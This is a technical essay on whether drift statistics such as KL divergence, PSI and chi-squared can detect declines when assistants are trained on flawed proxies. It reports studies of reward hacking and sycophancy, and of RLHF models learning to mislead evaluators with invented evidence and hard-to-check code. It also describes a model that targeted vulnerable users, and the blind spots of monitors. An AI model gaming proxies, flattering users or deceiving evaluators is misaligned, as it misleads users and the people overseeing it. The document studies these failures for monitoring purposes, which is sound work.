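Flattery is harder to count because it doesn't always involve a recognisable phrase. Raters may prefer replies that agree with them, and the reward model then learns to score agreement highly. OpenAI's April 2025 update shows that the resulting flattery can reach the public. A developer can count phrases such as "you're right", but Wang and colleagues point out that a model can also flatter by leaving out evidence against the user's view, or by building the whole reply on the user's assumption. In one benchmark of twelve models that the survey cites, sycophancy increased with model size, which Wang and colleagues attribute to larger models being better at inferring what the user believes.

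A model can become more overconfident whenever graders reward an assured answer more than "I don't know". In the table, half of the admissions of doubt disappear, but PSI stays below 0.1 even though the company counts these admissions. Customers could receive a delivery date with no warning that it is a guess.

Persuasive errors are the most difficult case, because reserving a bin for them requires knowing which answers are wrong, and a company that knew this would already be measuring true quality. An automatic grader may be no better at identifying them, since it has access to the final answer and the written reasoning but not to how the model reached its conclusion. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that models' written reasoning often does not reflect how they arrived at an answer. An invented justification may also be easier for the model to produce than a sound one.

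### Why KL ignores the direction of a shift

Wang and colleagues argue that KL divergence does not distinguish changes by their meaning, because it combines all the probability ratios into one number and treats every deviation alike. For example, if one update makes the assistant spot a fraudulent seller in one reply in 100 instead of one in 10,000, and another does the same for false refund confirmations, each has a KL of at least 0.036 nats. Swapping the labels "fraud warning" and "false confirmation" would not change the calculation. The same is true of PSI, and of maximum mean discrepancy if the kernel treats the two behaviours alike.

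The survey also claims that a model can exploit a previously improbable feature, such as a sycophantic tone, while barely affecting the overall KL. This does not hold when a rare behaviour spreads to every reply. If the reference model shows a behaviour in a fraction q of its replies, an updated model that always shows it must have a KL of at least log(1/q). For a behaviour that began in one reply in 10,000, this is 9.2 nats, which no developer would overlook. For one that began in every second reply, it is 0.69 nats. Exploiting a proxy therefore requires little KL if the behaviour was already common or if it stays occasional.

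The survey also cites Gao and colleagues and the later work on direct preference methods as evidence that severe over-optimisation occurs even under strict KL constraints. But in both, quality fell as KL rose, so they are weak evidence that severe over-optimisation happens at low KL.

### Does reinforcement learning teach or reweight?

Researchers disagree about how closely real training follows the reweighting formula. Most of the evidence comes from reasoning models trained on automatically checked answers, where the proxy is close to true quality. If this training mainly increases the frequency of outputs the base model could already produce, training on a worse proxy probably does the same in most cases.

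The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability s, the chance of solving it within k attempts is 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ. Suppose the base model solves each of two problems in 1% of attempts. Training raises the rate to 60% for one problem and lowers it to 0.01% for the other. Average pass@1 rises from 1% to 30%, while average pass@256 falls from 92% to 51%.

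*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but their base models caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts, k, grew. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems at k = 128 than its trained version. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the base model could also solve almost every problem that the trained model solved. The base model also gave high probabilities to the trained model's solutions, although this check covered only two problems. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, did let a model solve problems that its base model could not.

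In one experiment directly relevant to monitoring, adding a small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. The penalty was supposed to keep the model close to the base model, but it did not preserve the base model's rarer solutions. This is consistent with how little KL rises when a model drops an output.

The main objection is that a base model with hundreds of attempts can reach a right answer through bad reasoning. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. An 8-billion-parameter model judged the reasoning several times per solution, and the researchers checked some of the hardest cases by hand. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter Qwen model stayed ahead of its base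 model on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The advantage was less clear on two easier sets and absent on Minerva.

Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection and read some solutions themselves. Among the hardest problems that the base model solved, they found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 in GSM8K and 5 of 6 in AIME 2024. Six problems are too few to settle the question for AIME, and GSM8K is much easier. The larger test by Wen and colleagues is better evidence about competition problems, if their judge is reliable.

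Wen and colleagues' result is compatible with reweighting, however. Their theorem assumes that the model already produces both sound and unsound reasoning. It states that training makes sound reasoning more frequent if sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does. They also accept that training may reinforce unsound reasoning that happens to give the right answer. In their own run, the proxy, accuracy on the easier training questions, was close to 100% after 180 steps, but many of the correct answers still rested on flawed reasoning that the checker could not detect.

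Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, compared trained models with their base models question by question, with up to 16,384 attempts per question. One 1.5-billion-parameter model had gone through unusually long training designed to encourage new solutions. It solved 48 questions that its base model never solved, but lost 175 that its base model had solved. All eight trained models lost more questions than they gained. Average scores can hide such exchanges. For example, on one set of questions, a trained model and its base each solved 12, but only 10 were the same.

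The gains were real on some tasks. On three kinds of puzzle, a version of the long-trained model stayed ahead of its base model at every number of attempts shown. On a graph-colouring task, by contrast, both models solved 100% of questions within 2,048 attempts. The long-trained version solved 96% on the first attempt and the base model only 12%, so a developer comparing first attempts would have taken the difference for a new skill.

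Wu and colleagues also point out that a language model gives every possible token a probability above zero, unless its sampling settings exclude some, so strictly speaking the support never changes and every update is a reweighting. In practice, it matters how improbable a solution was before training. If the base model fails a problem 8,192 times in a row, its true success rate is probably below 0.037%. A trained model that solves the same problem half the time must then have a KL of at least 3.3 nats on that prompt. Outputs that are new for practical purposes therefore clearly raise KL on the prompts where they occur.

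Small changes to individual steps can also add up to a solution that the base model would practically never find. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It then solves the problem about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate of each step to 90%, the model solves the problem 12% of the time. Each step only reweights two options the base model already produces, and adds 0.37 nats of KL divergence from the base model, but the total for the whole solution is 7.4 nats. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) similarly argues that training on simple subtasks lets a model build complex chains of reasoning that were absent from the base model.

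*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by a team at Alibaba, measured how training changed the next-token probabilities of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. After training without a KL penalty, the Jensen-Shannon divergence from the base model was close to zero at more than 83% of token positions. With a more restrictive method, the share was more than 98%. At the other positions, training mostly shifted probability among tokens that were already likely under the base model. These few positions accounted for the improvement in accuracy. Inserting a small share of the trained model's tokens into the base model's text gradually recovered the gain, and a similarly small share of base-model tokens removed it from the trained model's text. Exploiting a proxy's errors could presumably require changing equally few tokens.

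Other work from 2026 tends to support reweighting, though some of the evidence is indirect. *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains* (2026) combined training gains from several subjects in one model, which improved accuracy on single attempts but did not measurably widen the range of problems solved. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) found that weights change almost linearly during training, and interprets this as evidence that training amplifies solutions established early on. But a linear change in weights does not show which outputs the base model could already produce.

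A rise in pass@k also does not show whether training taught the model something new or only reweighted outputs it could already produce. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, tracked a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model through 13 checkpoints on GSM8K. Pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3% and pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%, yet they conclude that the model had the knowledge before training. That is possible, because a solution whose frequency rises from one attempt in 1,000 to one in 100 becomes about four times as likely to appear within 256 attempts. But the same rise would also fit a model that had learned something new.

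*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey of both sides, suggests that findings often conflict because base models differ in how well they already fit the task. A model that fits the task well has less to learn, so more of its training consists of reweighting outputs it already produces. The support assistant could answer customers competently before it was tuned on ratings, so its updates are likely to be mostly reweighting. However, none of these experiments involved training on user ratings. A flawed proxy can also push a model towards outputs its original version would almost never have written, as happened with the Llama model that learned to invent a usage policy.

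## What a small divergence does and does not guarantee

If false refund confirmations rise from one reply in 10,000 to one in 100, KL divergence must be at least 0.036 nats. A developer who measures 0.036 nats therefore knows that no behaviour that started at one reply in 10,000 now exceeds one in 100. This guarantee covers every behaviour, including those nobody thought to check, and is the best argument for using drift statistics.

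### Pinsker's inequality

The best-known guarantee of this kind is Pinsker's inequality. Take any loss between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for any other. Then

|average loss under π − average loss under π0| ≤ √(KL(π ‖ π0) / 2).

To see why, put every reply that π gives more often than π0 into one bin and all other replies into another. Let p and q be the shares of the first bin under π and π0. The average loss rises most, by p − q, when the loss is 1 throughout the first bin and 0 throughout the second. Binning cannot raise KL, so the KL over replies is at least the KL over these two bins. The two-bin KL is at least 2(p − q)² because, as a function of p, it has a minimum of zero at p = q and its second derivative, 1/(p(1 − p)), is at least 4.

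Best-of-4 has a KL of 0.64 nats, so Pinsker's inequality guarantees only that a failure rate rises by no more than 56 percentage points. Above 2 nats the limit exceeds 100 points and is uninformative, and reinforcement-learning runs often go far beyond that. To be sure that no failure rate has changed by more than one percentage point, a developer would need a KL below 0.0002 nats over the whole reply. Differences in software can add more than that at a single token.

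Pinsker's inequality is nearly exact for behaviours that start out common. Raising a behaviour from 50% to 63% of replies requires a KL divergence of at least about 0.036 nats, and the inequality limits the rise at that KL to 13 points. The limit is far too loose for the false confirmations, which rise by only one point at the same KL, because it does not depend on how rare they were to begin with.

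Quality scores often have no fixed range. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* shows that a similar limit holds if the score is sub-Gaussian under the reference model, meaning that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ:

|average score under π − average score under π0| ≤ σ · √(2 · KL(π ‖ π0)).

If quality has light tails, its average can move by at most 1.1σ at a KL of 0.64 nats and by at most 4.5σ at 10 nats. For somewhat heavier tails, the limit has an extra term proportional to KL. These limits apply to gains as well as losses, and Aminian and colleagues use Pinsker's inequality to bound how much best-of-n can improve true quality. A small KL therefore means that average quality has not moved far in either direction, provided its tails are light.

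### The chi-squared bound

Chi-squared divergence gives a limit that takes account of rarity. It is

χ²(π ‖ π0) = sum over replies of (π − π0)² / π0,

which equals the average density ratio over the updated model's replies, minus 1. Let f be any score, with mean m and standard deviation σ under π0. The differences π − π0 add up to zero, so subtracting m from f changes nothing:

change in the mean of f = sum of (π − π0) · (f − m) = sum of [√π0 · (f − m)] · [(π − π0)/√π0].

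By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a sum of products is at most the square root of the product of the two sums of squares. Here the squares of the first bracket add up to σ² and those of the second to χ², so

|change in the mean of f| ≤ σ · √χ².

For the false confirmations, χ² is at least 0.98. A yes-or-no event with probability 0.0001 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so a χ² of 0.98 limits the rise to 0.0099, which is the rise that occurred. The behaviour that goes from 50% to 63% has the same KL but a χ² of 0.07, so χ² is about 14 times as large for the rare behaviour.

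χ² is harder to measure, though. In the example, half of the average density ratio comes from the 1% of replies that are false confirmations. A sample of 100 replies has a 37% chance of containing no false confirmations, and the estimate of χ² would then be slightly below zero.

Chi-squared also grows very fast with KL, because it is always at least e^KL − 1. For a model that has moved 10 nats, chi-squared is at least 22,000, so the limit on how far any score's mean can shift is at least 148 standard deviations.

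### Capping the density ratio

A stricter approach is to limit the density ratio of every reply. If no reply is more than c times as likely under π as under π0, then for any cost that is never negative,

average cost under π ≤ c · average cost under π0.

This follows at once, because each term in the average grows by at most a factor of c.

Jessica Taylor used this idea in a 2016 paper on quantilizers. A quantilizer ranks the reference model's outputs by proxy score, keeps the top share q, and picks one of these at random, so its density ratio never exceeds 1/q. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of her work, gives the example of a system that is told to win money on the stock market and might cause a crash because its goal doesn't mention crashes. Even with the same goal, a quantilizer that keeps the top 1% is at most 100 times as likely to cause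 a crash as the reference model.

Best-of-n has a cap of n, so we can use it to compare the limits. The table shows the highest rate each limit allows for a failure that initially occurred in one reply in 10,000.

| Limit | Best-of-4 | Best-of-16 | Best-of-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinsker | 56% | 96% | none |
| KL, given the starting rate | 11% | 26% | 47% |
| Chi-squared | 1.1% | 2.7% | 7.0% |
| Density-ratio cap | 0.04% | 0.16% | 1% |

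The cap on the density ratio gives by far the tightest limit, but a developer can rely on it only if the method enforces it. Sampling can't confirm that the cap holds, because a reply that breaks it may not appear in the sample. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty doesn't enforce a fixed cap, and density ratios can become very large when the penalty coefficient β is small.

The guarantee also treats everything the proxy leaves out as a cost. The LessWrong essay *when to use quantilization* describes this as the setting in which the original theorems apply, and explains the intuition that a teacher may forget some possible failures but should not overlook mistakes they often make themselves. The guarantee may not prevent the loss of benefits that the proxy leaves out. If one in ten replies about payments used to carry a warning, an update can remove every warning without raising any density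 ratio above 1.11. Counting each missing warning as a cost would not help, because the warning is already missing from 90% of the reference model's replies, and even a cap of 2 would allow it to be missing from all of the updated model's replies.

All these limits are relative to the reference model, and are worth little if it is unreliable.

### When the proxy's errors have heavy tails

KL divergence limits the average of a score only if the score's tails are light. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if the proxy score is heavy-tailed under π0, an updated model can have an arbitrarily high average proxy score with a KL arbitrarily close to zero. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential. They write the proxy score as true quality plus an error, and heavy-tailed errors can make the proxy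 score heavy-tailed.

The proof constructs such a model. Choose a large value t, and let F be the reference model's probability of a reply with a proxy score above t. The updated model gives these replies with total probability c/t and leaves the proportions within each group unchanged. Each of them scores more than t, so together they add at least about c to the average score. The KL is roughly

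(c/t) · log( (c/t) / F ).

With heavy tails, −log F grows more slowly than t, so the KL shrinks to zero as t increases. With a light tail such as F = e^(−t), −log F equals t, so the KL stays near c.

The table works this out for c = 10, so the average proxy score rises by about 10 points or more in every row.

| t | Share of replies above t after the update | KL if F = 1/t³ | χ² if F = 1/t³ | KL if F = e^(−t) |
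|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 100,000 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0024 | 10 million | 10 |
| 10 million | 0.0001% | 0.00003 | 1 billion | 10 |

The chi-squared divergence grows without bound even as the KL divergence approaches zero. With this tail, the proxy score has a finite standard deviation, so the chi-squared bound implies that its average could rise this much only if the chi-squared divergence were large.

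An updated model can get a huge proxy score without any improvement in true quality, an outcome Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. Such a model behaves like the reference model almost all the time but very occasionally gives a reply with an extreme proxy score. If true quality is light-tailed, its average must return to the reference model's level as KL divergence approaches zero.

The theorem shows that such models exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. In the first row of the table, the reference model gives a high-scoring reply once in a billion attempts, so a training run that samples a million replies would probably never include one, unless earlier updates had made them more common. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the proxy score and KL both grow during training. They are more worried about training that holds KL at a fixed target. In their toy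 model, the most efficient way to keep raising the proxy score is then to make each exploit more extreme while letting the quality of other replies fall.

A developer could look for such exploits in the highest proxy scores rather than in the average KL. In the case in the second row of the table, the developer would need about 30,000 replies to have a 95% chance of seeing an exploit.

### Are real reward models light-tailed?

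Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a 1.4-billion-parameter model built on Pythia. They used both to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The Pythia model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on the Llama texts looked roughly normal. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, but random tokens are a less realistic reference than a chat model's output.

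Random sampling reveals little about the extreme tail, so they also searched for token sequences with very high scores. The highest-scoring one they found reached only 2.24, and its log-probability under the Llama model was about −1,340. A model that produced this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the Llama model and gain less than 0.03 points on the proxy. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences. Also, a light-tailed score suggests but does not prove that the error is light-tailed.

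Kwa and colleagues also prove that if error and true quality are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises the optimal model's true quality without limit. This seems to contradict Gao and colleagues' experiments, in which quality fell. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because error and quality are not independent in practice, since replies that the proxy overrates tend to have features that people dislike.

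The paper gives an example in which selecting for higher proxy scores eventually stops improving quality, even though the proxy's error has light tails and averages zero at every level of quality. True quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. For replies within one standard deviation of the mean, the proxy adds a normal error with mean zero and a standard deviation of 2, and for all others it is exact. About one reply in 190 is a mediocre one that the error lifts above a proxy score of 5, while only about one in 3.5 million is truly that good. Selecting for ever higher proxy scores therefore mostly selects mediocre replies with large positive errors. The paper gives the limit of their average quality as 0, whereas the formula gives 1, but quality stops improving in either case.

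Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, also drop the independence that El-Mhamdi and Hoang had assumed. They model optimisation as keeping only outputs with a proxy score above a threshold m, which they then raise. If quality and error are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c, average quality approaches

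m · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

They require quality to vary more than the error, which makes the fraction positive. Quality then keeps rising even though its correlation with the proxy falls to zero among the outputs that remain. They call this benign Goodhart. The result does not apply to Kwa and colleagues' example, because quality and error are not jointly normal there.

When errors are heavy-tailed, dependence between error and quality can make optimisation harmful rather than just useless. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's second model, quality is never negative and averages 1, and the largest errors tend to occur where quality is lowest. With one choice of tail, average quality among outputs with a proxy score above 20 is only about 0.0025. A lighter tail makes quality fall faster as the threshold rises, because very large errors then occur only at even lower quality. So the weight of the tail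 alone does not determine how bad over-optimisation gets.

### Proxies that correlate with true quality

These results assume particular distributions for the error. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) need only the correlation between proxy and true quality on the reference model's outputs. They argue that designers choose a proxy because it tracks the goal under the behaviour the designers expect. Driving speed, for example, is a sensible proxy for a short commute as long as people drive normally. They define reward hacking as optimising such a proxy until true quality drops below the reference level, so the definition excludes a model whose true quality has passed its peak but is still above that level.

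Let r be the correlation, which must be positive, and measure both changes in standard deviations under π0. Then

change in true quality ≥ (1/r) · [ change in proxy − √((1 − r²) · χ²(π ‖ π0)) ].

The proof applies the chi-squared bound to the part of the proxy that true quality does not explain. In standardised units, this residual is the proxy score minus r times the true quality, and its variance under π0 is 1 − r². Optimisation can raise the residual's average by at most √((1 − r²) · χ²), so any further rise in the proxy must come from higher true quality.

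Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy has risen by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1, true quality has risen by at least half a standard deviation. If χ² is 4, the lower limit is −0.25, so the company can no longer be sure that quality has improved. The proxy rises by the same amount in both cases, so the company needs a drift statistic to tell them apart.

This is the most direct use of a divergence for monitoring, because it needs true-quality scores only for the reference model's outputs. The support company could have staff judge a sample of old replies once, estimate r, and use the result for later updates. But a few hundred old replies would probably contain no false refund confirmations. If such confirmations are disastrous and the proxy scores them highly, the true correlation could be well below the estimate, and the limit would be too optimistic.

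The lower limit may also be too pessimistic to be useful. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan construct cases in which some policy improves both proxy and true quality, but the lower limit never rises above zero. In such a case, a developer who optimises the limit instead of the raw proxy would still avoid reward hacking, but might get no provable improvement.

### Small changes in action, large changes in outcome

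The chi-squared divergence in this result compares occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure is the distribution of the situations it reaches and the actions it takes there. This matters for agents because their actions affect what happens next.

Suppose a claims agent can wrongly close a case at any step, and customers cannot reopen it. The reference agent does this 1% of the time per step and the updated agent 2%. The KL between their choices is only 0.004 nats per step while a case is open, but after 50 steps the reference agent has wrongly closed 39% of cases and the updated agent 64%. Summing the divergence over the steps gives 0.12 nats, so averaging it makes the change look small, much as a per-token average does when a single token is decisive.

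Laidlaw and colleagues prove that this problem is general. For a wide class of divergences that includes KL and chi-squared, no penalty on the average difference between action probabilities can guarantee an improvement in true quality. Their counterexample also doubles a small probability of moving to a state that cannot be reversed. In their simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. The optimised policy gives only slightly less insulin at each step, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

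For a chatbot that answers one message, the two comparisons are the same, because the prompt does not depend on the model and the reply is the only action. They differ in longer conversations and tool use, where a slightly different question from the assistant can lead to a very different conversation with the customer.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the divergences as training penalties in five environments. Three came from Pan and colleagues' collection: traffic, the COVID pandemic and glucose control. In the fourth, a language model was trained to score well on a small reward model, and a larger reward model measured true quality. In the fifth, a robot waters tomatoes in a grid but can stand in a sprinkler that makes all the plants look watered. In every case the proxy correlated with true quality under the reference policy, and optimising it without a penalty made true quality much worse.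 The table shows the median true reward over five runs (higher is better).

| Environment | Reference | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on actions | Chi-squared on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
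| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same as actions | not tested |
| Tomato grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The penalty in the occupancy column, which compares situations and actions together, beat both action penalties in all four environments where the two differ. Penalties on actions prevented the collapse but left the pandemic and glucose policies no better than the reference. Comparing situations alone gave the best pandemic score, −10.24 using KL, but in traffic the chi-squared version scored −2.18, worse than either penalty on actions.

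The evidence for chi-squared over KL is weaker than the evidence for occupancy over actions. For the language model, chi-squared and KL differ by 0.13 points, which is less than the KL runs' standard deviation of 0.27. Kwa and colleagues point out that KL is still weak against heavy tails when applied to occupancy measures, but these experiments do not isolate that problem.

The table also overstates how well every penalty would work in practice, because it shows results at the strength that gave the highest true reward, which a developer could not have identified without measuring true quality. Chi-squared and occupancy penalties did tend to work over a wider range of strengths, so a poor choice of strength would matter less for them.

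Laidlaw and colleagues estimated the occupancy divergence by training a classifier to distinguish the situations and actions of the two policies. A company could do the same for its own agents, as long as it runs both versions in the same test environment.

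## Declines that leave the overall mix of outputs unchanged

Comparing situations and actions together can also detect a decline in which a model gives the same replies as before, just as often, but to the wrong prompts. A comparison of the replies alone can miss this completely.

Suppose customers forward delivery messages to the support assistant, which labels each one "safe" or "dangerous". Half of the messages are genuine and half are scams. The reference model labels a genuine message "safe" with probability 0.9 and a scam "safe" with probability 0.1. An update swaps the two probabilities. Accuracy falls from 90% to 10%, but both models output "safe" half the time.

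| Statistic | Pooled | Per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0 | 1.76 nats |
| Population stability index | 0 | 3.52 |
| Squared MMD, strict kernel | 0 | 1.28 |
| Entropy before and after | 0.69 and 0.69 nats | 0.33 and 0.33 nats |

For each message, the KL divergence is 0.9 · log(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.9), or 1.76 nats. The pooled distances are zero whichever bins or kernel the company chooses, because the two replies have the same overall frequencies under both models. Entropy doesn't change even per prompt, because each model gives one reply with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1.

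The changes can also cancel when scams are rare. Suppose 5% of messages are scams. The reference model flags 90% of scams and 10% of genuine messages, for a total of 14 flags per 100 messages. If the updated model flags only 10% of scams but 14.2% of genuine messages, the total is still 14. The average per-prompt KL is only 0.096 nats, even though the assistant now misses 90% of scams.

An exact balance like this would normally be a coincidence, but a company could produce one unintentionally. If training penalises the assistant for flagging more or fewer than 14% of messages, the total will stay near 14% even if the assistant starts flagging the wrong messages.

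### What pooling discards

When both models answer the same prompts, the chain rule splits the per-prompt divergence into two parts:

per-prompt KL = KL between pooled replies + average KL between the prompts behind each reply.

The second part compares the prompts to which the updated model gives a particular reply with those to which the reference model gives it. In the first example, 90% of the messages that the reference model calls safe are genuine, but only 10% of those the updated model calls safe are. The KL divergence between these proportions is 1.76 nats, so the whole change lies in what the customer can infer from the word "safe".

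A company without access to probabilities can recover some of this second part by binning prompts and replies together. Suppose 80% of scams and 30% of genuine messages contain a link. The company sorts its logs into four bins, by whether the message had a link and whether the assistant called it safe. PSI is then 0.69, far above the usual cut-off of 0.25, even though a link is only a crude sign of a scam.

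### Confidence that means less

Suppose 600 of the assistant's 1,000 answers contain no hedging, both before and after an update. Their accuracy falls from 90% to 70%, so customers receive 180 confident errors instead of 60. A histogram of hedging does not change, so its PSI is zero.

Overall accuracy may not reveal the problem either. In the table, the update leaves the answers unchanged and only moves 120 hedges from wrong answers to right ones.

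| | Right before | Wrong before | Right after | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hedging | 540 | 60 | 420 | 180 |
| Hedging | 200 | 200 | 320 | 80 |

The assistant gets 740 answers right in both cases, but customers can no longer rely on its tone to decide which answers to check. If staff judged whether each answer was correct, PSI over the four combinations of hedging and correctness would be 0.33. Per-prompt KL can be computed without these judgements. The update could produce these totals by raising the probability of hedging from 0.1 to 0.9 on 150 questions and lowering it from 0.9 to 0.1 on another 150. The average KL would then be 0.53 nats.

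Recent work suggests that reasoning models' confidence can become a worse guide to correctness during training. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that when Qwen3-8B was trained with GRPO on automatically checked answers, its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and a measure of over-confidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362. A histogram of confidence scores would probably have shown this change in the mix of outputs, because the average moved by more than one standard deviation of the original scores. But once nearly all the scores are at the top of the scale, accuracy could fall further without visibly changing the histogram.

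Asking the model to state its confidence in words or numbers may not help detect these declines. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) found that stated confidence clusters on the same few values for right and wrong answers, even after training meant to make it accurate. A stable histogram of stated confidence would therefore be weak evidence that confidence still tracks correctness.

### Concept drift

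In both examples, the outputs keep their frequencies while their relation to the truth changes. Accuracy is

sum over outputs o of P(o) · P(correct | o),

and a pooled statistic compares only P(o). A change in the link to the truth is known as concept drift. The term usually describes a change in the world, after which the same inputs have different correct answers. For example, a bank's credit scores could keep the same distribution during a recession while the default rate doubles in every score band. PSI on the scores would remain zero.

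Quality can decline while the overall mix of outputs stays the same, either because the model changed or because the prompts or facts did. Per-prompt KL divergence between the old and new models is certain to register only the first kind of decline. Suppose the prompts and facts stay fixed, and let q(x, y) be the true quality of reply y to prompt x. A model's average quality on that prompt is the sum over replies of π(y|x) · q(x, y), where π(y|x) is the probability it gives to reply y. If both models give every reply the same probability, their average quality is the same. A decline caused by the model must therefore produce nonzero KL divergence on at least one prompt.

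Pinsker's inequality gives the minimum. If quality lies between 0 and 1 and its average falls by D, then

average per-prompt KL ≥ 2D².

In the scam example D is 0.8, so KL must be at least 1.28 nats, and the actual value is 1.76. Smaller declines can produce very little KL. If 120 of the assistant's 1,000 answers change from right to wrong, but its hedging does not get worse, the minimum KL is only 0.029 nats. Over 300-token replies that is about 0.0001 nats per token, which differences in software could easily hide. A real update would usually produce more KL than the minimum, but most of the extra could come from harmless changes.

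The guarantee covers only the prompts tested, and each prompt must include everything the model receives in deployment, such as its memory of the customer and the results of tool calls. If a model misbehaves only when its memory contains a certain detail, testing without that detail can give a KL of zero.

If the facts change and the model doesn't, KL is exactly zero. Suppose the courier shortens the period for claims from 30 days to 14, and the assistant keeps telling customers that they have 30. All its answers about the deadline are now wrong, but every drift statistic is zero apart from sampling noise. An update that teaches the assistant the new rule would raise these statistics, so a developer who treated low KL as a sign of quality would prefer the model that gives the wrong deadline. If the old version said "14 days" once in 100 replies and the new one always does, KL on questions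 about the deadline is at least 4.6 nats.

Quality can also fall because customers start asking harder questions. Per-prompt KL is again zero if the model has not changed, although pooled comparisons of one month's replies with the next month's may show a shift.

### When approval stops being evidence

In the scam example, the word "safe" stopped being evidence that a message was safe. Human approval can likewise stop being evidence of quality when a model is trained on feedback. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* with two models of 7 billion parameters. One read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs. They measured true quality by whether the answer was right, or whether the program passed all its unit tests, which averaged 34 per program.

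For question answering, the proxy was one of two reward models. A task-specific one imitated people's judgements of arguments like the model's, and a general one used votes from ChatbotArena, a website where people compare replies from different models. For programming, the proxy was whether a program passed its two simplest tests. Evaluators in a pilot study had checked programs similarly, writing an average of 2.4 simple tests each. The programming proxy correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 between one evaluator and another. True quality correlated with those verdicts at only 0.49.

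After reinforcement learning, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program. Each task had 250 questions, and the evaluators did not know which version of the model produced each output.

| Proxy | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
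| Questions, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

True correctness barely rose in any of the three experiments. If it had not changed at all for programs, nearly all the additional approvals would have gone to wrong programs, since approval rose by 14.3 points and the error rate by 14.4. The evaluators had not become careless, since they spent slightly longer on the updated model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The programming result is based on only 10 evaluators, and the evidence for it is much weaker, with a p-value of 0.049 compared with 0.003 for each of the question-answering results.

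As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on true correctness. Correctness then improved, and approval of wrong outputs rose much less than it did with the proxies. This suggests that the flawed proxies, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused most of the effect.

The updated question-answering model argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. The updated programming model's incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and a more complicated structure, which made errors harder to find. In one case, its program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests but passed every test the evaluator wrote. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

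We can only infer what the four statistics would have shown. PSI on the chosen answers, or on the share of correct outputs, would probably have been close to zero. KL divergence and MMD on the full text would probably have risen because of the new style of argument and code, and PSI on the number of helper functions might have risen too. It is hard to guess which way diversity would have changed, if at all. None of these statistics would have distinguished a more persuasive error from a better explanation.

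The experiment also weakens the case for the usual advice to read a model's replies when a shift statistic is high. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who check a few examples can be misled in the same way as the evaluators. They also trained a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input, but it did little better than guessing on the programs in this experiment. The same method had detected deliberately planted flaws in another model with an AUROC of 99.3%.

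### Harm to a few users

In the therapy-style experiment by Williams and colleagues, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, and the model learned to target them, so the overall mix of replies hardly needed to change. Follow-up experiments, in which half of the users were vulnerable, tested how much information the model needed to target them.

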